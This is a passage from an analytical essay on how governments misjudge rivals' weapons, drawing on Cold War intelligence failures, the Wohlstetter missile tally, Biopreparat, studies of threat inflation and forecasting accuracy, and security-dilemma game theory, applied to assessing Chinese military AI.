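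The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after an American report had repeated earlier estimates of when it would have one. On 3 September a US Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up the first radioactive traces, and Washington discovered its mistake within weeks. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months", according to the National Security Archive, but Houghton puts the error at almost four years. Hillenkoetter was counting from the earliest date the estimates considered possible, and Houghton from the date they considered most probable. A government that planned for the earliest possible date would have lost less than a year of preparation, much less than one that planned for the most probable date.

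The harm done by this late recognition is also uncertain. An accurate forecast would not have stopped the Soviet project, but it might have given the United States more time to build air defences and reconsider its reliance on an atomic monopoly. The CIA office that wrote the estimates closed in late 1950 after repeated investigations had condemned its work. Many were eager to "dance on its grave", according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

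In August 1950, the CIA overestimated the Soviet nuclear arsenal. A memorandum that month credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs that it could use against the United States, but Garthoff writes that the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

### Wohlstetter's tally

After satellites showed that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favor, US forecasts were too low. In October 1963, the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by 1969, but it had 858. A year later, they forecast the same range for mid-1970, when the Soviet Union had 1,371, almost twice the top of the range. Even the Air Force had expected no more than 900. The drafters assumed that the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and would not try to match the American total, although the United States had already decided that it needed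 more than 1,000 for deterrence.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested a popular claim that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces and so raced against itself. To measure the error, he collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972, leaving out those that only predicted the completion of launchers already under construction.

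| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | Top of range reached the actual number | Average midpoint as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | — |

These ratios understate the error because they include weapons that American analysts could already see. The Soviet ICBM force grew three times as much as predicted in the midpoint forecasts, and the submarine missile force grew twice as much as predicted.

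The tally refutes the claim that forecasts were always too high, at least for those years and weapons. But the errors in the 51 forecasts are not independent, since all eleven ICBM forecasts concern the same Soviet build-up and most share the same assumption about its purpose. Wohlstetter's period also begins after the missile gap, and he counted only offensive weapons. In the late 1960s, according to Garthoff, the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 missile-defense launchers. It built one system, around Moscow, and later agreed to a limit of 100 launchers.

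Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered Wohlstetter in the same magazine in 1975. He argued that both countries were buying weapons that added nothing to their safety, and that the United States should try restraint to see if Moscow would follow. People still disagree about what Wohlstetter meant. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* interprets him as saying that the Soviet Union was rushing ahead while the United States ambled backward. The association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) includes letters objecting that he never called American strategic spending insufficient.

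Low forecasts do not prove that the United States spent too little. Wohlstetter held that neither overestimating nor underestimating a rival's weapons automatically leads to larger budgets, and underestimates can waste money too. *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (Wohlstetter 1974) gives the example of the expensive air defences that the United States built in the 1950s because planners did not expect to face ICBMs before the late 1960s.

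The agencies corrected the low forecasts between 1969, when they concluded that Moscow wanted at least rough parity, and 1972, when an arms control agreement froze the number of launchers. The low forecasts seem to have done little direct military harm. The United States had started putting several warheads on each missile, and in 1980 it still had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

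The political damage was greater, because the surprise helped push estimates too high again. Garthoff argues that the low forecasts fed a second missile gap scare in the 1970s, which was also the period of Team B. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reports that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. By Garthoff's figures, it had 10,700 strategic warheads in 1990, including those on submarines and bombers. Wohlstetter describes an earlier swing after Sputnik, when he thinks the agencies overestimated ICBMs partly because they had just discovered that they had underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could test one.

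### Biopreparat

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed to ban biological weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so its members had to presume that the others would comply. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, and American officials doubted that such weapons were of much military use. These officials grew more suspicious of the Soviet Union after a 1979 outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, which the Soviet government blamed on infected meat, but they had little idea how large the Soviet weapons programme was.

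The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In congressional testimony, the historian Milton Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 facilities belonging to three ministries and to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, gives a similar number in *Biohazard*. He describes Biopreparat as a state pharmaceutical agency whose main job was to make weapons from dangerous viruses, toxins and bacteria.

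The Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war, so the main effect of recognizing them late was that its opponents were less safe than they thought. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska, which left NATO's forces in Europe as the likely targets. The correction began in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet research facility defected to Britain. The following March, the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the programme, as the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts. The correction is still incomplete because Russia keeps the archives and the most important sites closed.

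Soviet officials had meanwhile made the opposite error, refusing to believe that the United States had ended its germ weapons programme. This was partly because American intelligence had spread false stories of a secret programme to mislead Moscow. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas argue in their history that the false belief led Soviet officials to produce more anthrax, and "may have led to the massive expansion" of that work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

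In his testimony, Leitenberg said that the American disinformation had not affected Moscow's decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true if Moscow had its own reasons for cheating and the disinformation affected only how much anthrax it made. The United States had publicly renounced these weapons, but Moscow still presumed that it was hiding some. Two rival governments can therefore misjudge each other's restraint at the same time.

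### What the record can establish

These cases are famous because someone made a large mistake, so they cannot show how often assessments are wrong. Correct assessments attract little attention. Between 1954 and early 1957, for example, American agencies predicted that the first Soviet ICBMs would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After Sputnik, they changed their prediction to 1958 or 1959. Historians have written much more about the later estimates than about the earlier ones.

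A less selective list of errors is more balanced. Garthoff records a number of forgotten errors from the 1950s that had no important influence on policy. The agencies underestimated the growth of Soviet military spending, the size of the armed forces early in the decade, the medium bomber fleet and the production of enriched uranium. They overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters and, later in the decade, the size of the armed forces. The list covers only errors, but they are split evenly, four in each direction, whereas someone who knew only about the bomber and missile gaps would have expected nearly all of them to be overestimates.

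Deterrence makes it harder to judge whether past estimates were too high. In November 1950 a national estimate warned of a grave danger of war that would peak around 1952. No such war came. The Soviet Union may never have intended to start one, or American rearmament may have persuaded it not to. Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could win a nuclear war. This counts against the more alarming estimates, but American weapons may have been one reason Soviet leaders did not think they could win.

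A government therefore cannot get from this record the prior probability it needs to use an action threshold. Past assessments have erred in both directions, and a presumption adopted to correct the last mistake may cause the next one. Estimates tend to go wrong when they depend on decisions a rival has not yet made. Wohlstetter found that officials' forecasts of the completion of missile launchers already under construction were on average within 3% of the right number. Their large errors concerned launchers that Soviet leaders had not yet decided to build.

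### Missiles and software

American analysts could misjudge Soviet missile plans and still discover the mistake before the missiles were ready, because an ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to build and then stayed in place. In 1962 the agencies unanimously concluded that Moscow would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba, but U-2 spy planes found missiles there before the deployment was complete. President John F. Kennedy had time to respond because the Soviet Union had to ship, assemble and install large equipment in the open.

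Military software gives much less warning than missiles do, because an army can copy a finished model to a thousand computers in an afternoon. Analysts would also learn much less from counting copies than from counting missiles, since one copy may be enough to break into a network. Estimates of what a rival's software can do therefore resemble the least accurate parts of the missile forecasts, which depended on guesses about decisions nobody could observe.

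Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is a closer precedent for military AI. It used equipment that also had peaceful uses, in buildings whose function could not be seen from the air, and the outside world learned its scale from a defector 17 years after the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The comparison is limited because AI research is far more open. Nobody outside the Soviet programme could examine its anthrax, but an American analyst can download a Chinese model and test it.

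Armed robots, drone launchers and very large data centres are more like missiles, so a government that misjudges them has a fair chance of discovering its mistake. But it could mistakenly presume for many years that a rival's hacking tools or decision-support systems are threatening, or that they are harmless.

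## Why agencies, politicians and companies lean toward one error

A government can work out a sensible action threshold and then fail to use it. The analysts, ministers and executives who judge a rival's AI face inquiries, elections and falling sales, but they do not personally bear the losses from a lost war or a wasted budget. They can therefore end up using a threshold far from the one that the country's losses would justify.

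### Blame

Suppose recognizing a threat late would do a country four times as much harm as a false alarm. The country should then act once the probability of a threat reaches 20%. An official who expects fifty times as much blame for a missed threat as for a false alarm will want to act at about 2%. Blame is often uneven in this way because a missed attack has a date and victims, while nobody may ever discover that an alarm was false.

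Agencies can also shift toward the opposite error. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics blamed American agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of September 2001, and then for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq. In what Tetlock and Mellers call "accountability ping-pong", an agency criticized for missing a threat lowers its threshold for warnings. It then issues more false alarms, gets a reputation for them, and raises the threshold again.

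They object that moving the threshold doesn't help analysts tell real threats from harmless advances. An invented example shows how little an agency may gain. In it, 50 of 1,000 advances are real threats. Analysts score each advance by how threatening the evidence looks and raise an alarm if the score is above a cut-off. Real threats score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of harmless advances. The first three rows of the table use the same analysts with different cut-offs, and the last row uses better analysts. A miss counts as a loss of 20 units and a false alarm as a loss of 1.

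| | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 47 | 3 | 293 | 353 |
| Middle cut-off | 42 | 8 | 151 | 311 |
| High cut-off | 35 | 15 | 63 | 363 |
| Better analysts | 47 | 3 | 63 | 123 |

An agency that switches between the low and high cut-offs loses about 358 units on average, more than one that keeps a middle cut-off. Better analysts reduce losses far more than any change of cut-off does. Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how much real agencies could improve.

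### Crying wolf

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that a more sensitive warning system reduces the risk of surprise but produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive to the next warning. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian attack that never came. When Egypt massed troops again that autumn, Israeli leaders put off a full mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

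Even a well-chosen threshold can cause this problem. In the earlier worked example, a state that waited for the indicator raised 235 alarms, of which 190 were false. A minister who has seen about four false alarms for every real one may start to discount them all, and the response then depends on the minister's private threshold rather than the one the analysts chose. A presumption of threat makes this worse because it raises the alarm before there is any evidence. If officials describe every new Chinese model as a military danger, they will have trouble getting attention for one that is dangerous.

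### Selling a threat

Political scientists who study threat inflation mostly focus on leaders who want the public to be afraid. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), measure threat inflation against the concern that a disinterested analysis would justify, but such an analysis may not exist in a dispute over secret weapons.

Chaim Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) explains how the Bush administration persuaded Americans to support the invasion of Iraq. In theory, opponents, journalists and outside experts in a democracy should expose a weak case for war. Kaufmann argues that the White House could avoid their scrutiny because it controlled the intelligence and chose what to release. Its authority in foreign policy gave its claims extra weight, and the press and the opposition did little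 to challenge them in the fearful months after September 2001. For instance, officials spoke publicly about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but government centrifuge experts who doubted their claims could not dispute them publicly.

Outsiders cannot check a claim about a classified Chinese military AI system, and a politician faces few consequences for overstating it. Quaggin (2026), in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, reports warnings from Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks that China is eroding America's lead. Casting the two countries as superhero and supervillain presumes that China's intent is hostile before anyone has examined its weapons. Chinese politicians face similar temptations. In Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, Van Jackson accuses officials on both sides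 of manipulating hostility for political, strategic and personal gain.

Independent experts may not correct politicians if they are worried about their careers. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, emailed 7,841 people at 102 American think tanks and similar organisations in 2023, and 495 completed a survey about China. They told a random half that their answers were anonymous and asked the other half to type in their names. Giving a name made little difference across the whole sample. But 108 respondents said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China, and in this group, people who had to give their names were more likely to call China an enemy and to want rapid containment, with shifts of roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

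This evidence is only suggestive, because the response rate was 6.3% and Cerny and Truex had not planned the comparison within the pressured group in advance. Some respondents also dropped out when asked for their names, though Cerny and Truex think this made the effect look smaller than it was. In 55 interviews, they found that outright self-censorship was less common than what they call discourse mirroring, in which people present their own ideas in the language of threat to make them more persuasive.

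Specialists who answered anonymously were more divided than talk of a Washington consensus implies. After weighting for party, about 34% agreed that the United States had to contain China rapidly to stay safe, and 43% disagreed. A minister who hears only what specialists say under their own names could easily overestimate how many of them see an urgent threat.

### Reasons to underestimate

Governments also have reasons to play threats down, most obviously to limit spending. In 1919 the British government told its armed forces to plan on the assumption that the empire would not fight a major war for ten years. It later renewed the assumption daily, and dropped it only in 1932. The Treasury found this presumption of safety, known as the "Ten Year Rule", very useful, but it left Britain with less time to rearm against Germany.

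Diplomacy can also lead governments to understate a threat. From 1985, American law allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents kept certifying this while they needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. President George H. W. Bush declined to do so in 1990. Pakistan's programme had advanced by then, but the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan had also left Washington freer to acknowledge it.

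Optimism made Israel's error in 1973 worse. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range aircraft and missiles, so it did not see the build-up along the Suez Canal as preparation for an attack. An American official who is sure that export controls have crippled Chinese AI could make the same kind of mistake.

Partisans tend to notice only the other side's bias. Tetlock and Mellers write that liberals suspect conservative analysts of exaggerating Iraq's weapons to justify war, while conservatives suspect liberal analysts of playing down North Korean and Iranian nuclear progress to help negotiations. The threat-inflation literature grew largely out of the Iraq war, so it covers exaggeration much more than complacency. Cold War missile estimates erred badly in both directions, so they give no reason to assume that threats are always exaggerated.

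### Who profits from a Chinese threat

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in the American magazine WIRED that a nonprofit called Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. The influencers got suggestions to talk about risks to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Xiao Junyong, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, puts the price at $5,000 per video, citing American media.

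Build American AI grew out of Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Texas Tribune (2026) names Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, among its backers. An affiliate's advertisement for a Texas congressional candidate did not mention AI, only investment in technology to "defeat China". Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI would advertise for the industry's legislative programme, above all for federal rather than state regulation. Fear of Chinese competition helps that campaign, since companies can argue that a patchwork of state rules benefits China.

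Chinese state media use the story for their own purposes. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) treats Lorenz's findings as part of a wider American effort to hype a Chinese AI threat. Xiao, writing for the same outlet, argues that the campaign distracts Americans from AI's energy costs and effect on jobs, and helps the industry get subsidies and lighter regulation. Xiao also recommends encouraging foreign developers and users to post favourable videos about Chinese AI on the same platforms.

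Lorenz's report is good evidence that people with money at stake want Americans to worry about Chinese AI, but it isn't evidence for or against a threat from the PLA. Much of the suggested material was about privacy and employment, so a viewer could believe all of it without learning anything about Chinese weapons.

Some investors extend the presumption to their critics at home. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that wealthy technology investors have spread the claim that China pays local activists to oppose American data centres. The fund manager Gavin Baker said on a podcast that there "might be a CCP-funded campaign", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. The investors have been unable to link their opponents directly to China, although WNYC does not rule out Chinese influence on the wider debate about AI infrastructure.

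Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) are worried about safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to justify putting unreliable systems into military use. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

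If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, the harm from a false alarm includes accidents and failures in the state's own rushed weapons, which a calculation limited to money and trade would miss. But they also treat the military value of AI as largely unproven. If fast adoption did give China a real advantage, some loss of reliability might be acceptable. By their argument, elected officials should still decide how much to accept, since the companies would profit from underestimating the loss.

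Chip sellers have an interest in looser export controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter when Washington began requiring licences for the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Its spokesperson has said that China has plenty of processors of its own, which implies that refusing to sell it chips would achieve little. People who want tighter controls and people who want looser ones can therefore both have reasons to exaggerate Chinese capability, though they disagree about whether American chips add to it.

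A company's financial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it does reduce how much the claim should change an estimate of the threat. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence either way. A company's statement is more informative when it costs the company sales.

### Seeing one's own weapons from the other side

Some misjudgements are honest. People who know their own weapons are for defence may not realise how threatening those weapons look to a rival, which makes a security dilemma worse. The political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), with parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, and more of it among Chinese respondents.

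They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other country's point of view. This changed respondents' policy preferences, but often towards escalation. That may be because people bring their existing beliefs to the exercise, so someone who already thinks Beijing is aggressive will imagine its aggression in more detail. Abbe (2026), in a study for American military readers, also warns that perspective-taking between Americans and Chinese can make conflict worse.

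Other experiments have had more encouraging results. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* describes one in which Americans were asked to take the perspective of India's or China's leader before giving their views on treaty limits on carbon emissions or tactical nuclear weapons. Doing so could raise support for cooperation, depending on the respondent's party. Most of the effect came from warmer feelings towards the other country rather than from strategic calculation, so the exercise probably would not help an analyst judge the threat from a drone swarm.

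The officials who write threat assessments may not be very different from ordinary citizens. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the gap between them. Discussion among officials may also do little to correct their biases. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices, and that diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. In another experiment, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived. A committee's presumption may therefore be harder to rebut than a single analyst's.

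The choice of advisers also matters. Kertzer and three co-authors studied 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents became more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own views.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

David Mandel and Alan Barnes's *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014) is one of the few studies to check real intelligence forecasts against what happened. It covers 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities, taken from the reports of a Canadian government unit. The analysts did very well, giving clearly higher probabilities to events that occurred than to events that did not. Senior analysts did this better than junior ones.

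The intelligence officers' main fault was expressing more doubt than their record justified, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered most for policy. This underconfidence fits Tetlock and Mellers's account of people protecting themselves from blame, though it may surprise readers who expect them to exaggerate.

Underconfident analysts can still cause false alarms. Suppose they say 10% about events that happen 2% of the time. A government that takes a minor precaution whenever the forecast exceeds 4.8% will act on every one of these forecasts, although it should act on none. At high probabilities, underconfidence has the opposite effect. A government that takes drastic precautions only above 95% will hold back when its analysts say 90% about something that is really 98% likely, even though the evidence would support acting.

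The Canadian results may not carry over to forecasts about a rival's secret weapons. Analysts know by a set date whether a forecast about an election or a ceasefire was right, so they can learn from their errors. They may not find out for years whether a forecast about Chinese hacking software was right.

### Standards, numbers and rival teams

After the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress required American intelligence agencies to adopt common analytic standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, timely and politically independent, and lists nine elements of good tradecraft. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. An analyst following the directive who presumed that China's intent was hostile would have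 to identify that as an assumption in the report.

It is less clear that the standards make analysis more accurate. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people agree on which reports meet them. Fifteen raters, all humanities graduates with experience of marking essays, spent four days grading 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was 0.37, which counts as poor. Averaging the marks of three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. Raters graded the accuracy of a report's judgements by whether it stated them clearly and without conditions, so a report could earn full marks for accuracy and turn out to be wrong.

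The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being right. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, make a similar complaint about structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step exercises that agencies teach to reduce bias. In the best-known technique, analysts list competing hypotheses and mark how consistent each piece of evidence is with each one. Its inventor, the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, saw little need to test it and preferred "common sense judgment". In a later experiment, analysts trained in the technique were more likely than untrained colleagues to give probabilities that contradicted one another. Mandel and Tetlock also suspect that constant warnings against overconfidence mostly produce underconfidence.

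Stating probabilities as numbers has better support. In 1951 an American estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Directive 203 now assigns percentage ranges to such phrases, but the ranges are wide. "Very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so a minister who reads that a Chinese system is very unlikely to be a threat should still act if the threshold for action is 4.8%, but not if it is 20%.

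Exact numbers also let an agency score its analysts and correct their habits. Making cautious forecasts more extreme improved their calibration in the Canadian data and in a large American forecasting tournament. Averaging several people's independent estimates also helps, because their random errors partly cancel. A committee loses this advantage when its members hear one another's views before forming their own.

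Tetlock and Mellers want scoring to separate the analyst's job from the politician's. Analysts would receive the same penalty for overestimating a threat as for underestimating it, and elected leaders would decide openly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A vice president who wanted to act on a 1% chance could argue publicly for doing so but could not press analysts to raise their estimate to 50%. Politicians may not welcome the arrangement, since few would admit to accepting any risk of a radiological bomb in an American city.

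Competing teams are another common proposal, but Team B showed the risk of choosing a team for its pessimism and not scoring its forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers prefer adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides agree beforehand on what evidence would make each less confident. In their example, the sides disagree about whether China's intentions are expansionist or defensive. The optimists might have to lower their confidence from 90% to 75% if the Chinese navy behaved more aggressively in the South China Sea by 2014 than they expected. In May 2014 China moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam also claimed, but without a forecast on record, each side could interpret the move as support for its view.

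Tetlock and Mellers were not sure that the method would work outside science, and even researchers find it hard to agree on a fair test. For humanoid soldiers, it would mean asking both those who presume a threat and those who doubt it to estimate the probability that the PLA will have an armed humanoid in an operational unit by a certain date. They would also have to say in advance how much they would change their views if that did not happen.

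## How a rival responds to being presumed a threat

In the 1970s Richard Perle, a Senate aide who later became an assistant secretary of defence, argued that the United States should respond to doubts about Soviet intentions by building more weapons. If the Soviet Union was aggressive, Americans would need them, and if it was not, they would only have wasted some money. The political scientist Robert Jervis cites this argument in *War and Misperception* (1988) as an example of how leaders with peaceful intentions assume that nobody else will find their weapons alarming.

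The formula for the action threshold can lead to the same mistake, because it treats the rival as unaffected by what the state does. Suppose again that a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and late recognition a loss of 20, so the threshold is 4.8%. Suppose also that the state's action turns one harmless rival in ten hostile, and that each new enemy adds a loss of 20. A false alarm then causes an average loss of 3 units instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 3/23, or about 13%. A state that puts the probability of a threat at 5% should now wait, whereas it should have acted under the original threshold.

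The rival's reaction also makes its behavior weaker evidence of a threat. In the earlier worked example, seeing a combat unit train with the new system raised the probability of a threat from 5% to about 19%. If feeling threatened leads 60% of harmless rivals to start such training, instead of 20%, the same observation raises the probability to only about 7%, but an analyst who ignores the reaction will still report 19%.

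### The security dilemma

John Herz, who named the security dilemma in 1950, thought it could trap even states that want only to be safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates the dilemma with the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half right, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British navy could also seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

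Leaders who overlook that a rival may feel threatened by them tend to treat its complaints as an admission of hostile intent. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether only a would-be aggressor had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible's line that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

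Acheson reasoned similarly about China. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border during the Korean War, he said there was no danger of China intervening in self-defence, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed that it had had no cause for alarm, and concluded that its only motive was unremitting hostility. Jervis adds that India could see the Chinese point of view in 1950, but saw China's attack on India in 1962 as unprovoked.

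### When firmness calms a conflict and when it makes it worse

Jervis describes two ways misjudgement can lead to war. In the deterrence model, based on the Second World War, an ambitious state underestimates how willing others are to fight, and their concessions encourage it. In the spiral model, based on the First World War, two states that could have settled their differences exaggerate each other's hostility, and each side's threats confirm the other's fears. Firmness prevents war in the first case but helps cause it in the second. According to Jervis, people who argue over the models mostly agree on how states behave and disagree about what a particular rival wants.

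MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's work, lists conditions for choosing between the two models. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will see any concession as weakness. Concessions are riskier if the rival is strong, its claims are illegitimate, or what it wants would help it take more. But if the rival sincerely believes in an illegitimate claim, standing firm may be more dangerous than conceding.

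For Taiwan, these conditions conflict. China is strong and would become stronger if it controlled the island's chip industry, which is a reason for firmness, but Beijing also seems to believe its claim is legitimate, which is a reason for caution. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that the research offers little guidance on when each model is likely to apply.

Rising tension does not prove that two rivals are in a spiral, either. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s and ended in the attack on Pearl Harbor, but Jervis does not consider this a spiral in the model's sense, because the threats revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan was willing to risk defeat to keep its dominance of China, and the United States was willing to fight rather than accept that dominance.

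Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders think well of their own decisions, and they notice a new weapon or an occupied territory more readily than a quiet withdrawal. This is his judgement rather than a count of cases, and he points out that scholars have studied conflicts much more than peaceful relationships. It is also a poor guide to the worst cases. Britain in the 1930s was so alert to the danger of a spiral that it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

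### A trust game

Two states can end up arming against each other even if neither wants to and both judge the situation correctly. A simple game, in the spirit of Andrew Kydd's work on trust, shows how. Each state chooses between restraint and arming without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | 0 |
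| Arm | 7 | 4 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. Jervis uses the same order of preferences and calls it the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters. The hunters can eat well if they all stay to trap a stag, but those who stay get nothing if someone else leaves to chase a rabbit.

Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint pays 10q on average and arming pays 7q + 4(1 − q), so restraint is at least as good when

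10q ≥ 4 + 3q, or q ≥ 4/7

which is about 57%. Suppose each state thinks there is a 70% chance that the other is peaceful, and that a hostile state always arms. If peaceful states always restrained, q would be 70% and restraint would pay. But a peaceful state may arm out of fear. If it restrains only 80% of the time, q is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, just below what is needed. Restraint is then worth 5.6 and arming 5.68, so both states arm. If both are in fact peaceful, each gets 4 when it could have had 10.

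In this example, both states arm because each doubts that the other trusts it, even though neither has misjudged the other's character. If a peaceful rival showed restraint 82% of the time instead of 80%, both would be better off showing restraint. A government that presumes a threat behaves as if q were zero, so it always arms. Once a peaceful rival realises this, it has no reason to show restraint either.

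Governments sometimes leave mutual restraint out of their calculations. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis observes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

The game also suggests ways to make restraint more likely. Jervis argues that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of restraining while the other side arms. If inspections gave enough warning to raise the payoff for that outcome from 0 to 2, restraint would be the better choice whenever q was at least 40%, so the two states above, with q at 56%, would both restrain. Breaking a large bargain into small steps helps in a similar way, because it limits what either side can lose at each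 step. A state that can survive a mistake can also wait longer to see what a rival intends. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, protected by the sea, with Austria, which had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown its intentions. Today the United States is in a position more like Britain's, while Taiwan's is closer to Austria's.

### The offensive realist reply

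John Mearsheimer, whose *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) is the best-known statement of offensive realism, would reject these payoffs. He argues that great powers can never be sure of one another's intentions, and that nobody will rescue a state that guesses wrong. He therefore considers restraint towards an ambitious rival a much worse mistake than arming against a peaceful one.

In the game, this changes the payoff for restraining while the rival arms. If that payoff is −20 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when q is at least 8/9, or about 89%. Few governments are that sure of a rival. A state could accept the trust game's reasoning and still arm because it thinks losing a military lead to China would be a catastrophe rather than a setback.

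Mearsheimer also makes the stronger claim that great powers want as much power as they can get because dominance is the best protection. On this view, arming while the rival restrains might now be worth 12, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, so each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. Trust no longer matters, and the Stag Hunt has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even then, Jervis notes, states that expect to play indefinitely may cooperate, since each can punish the other later.

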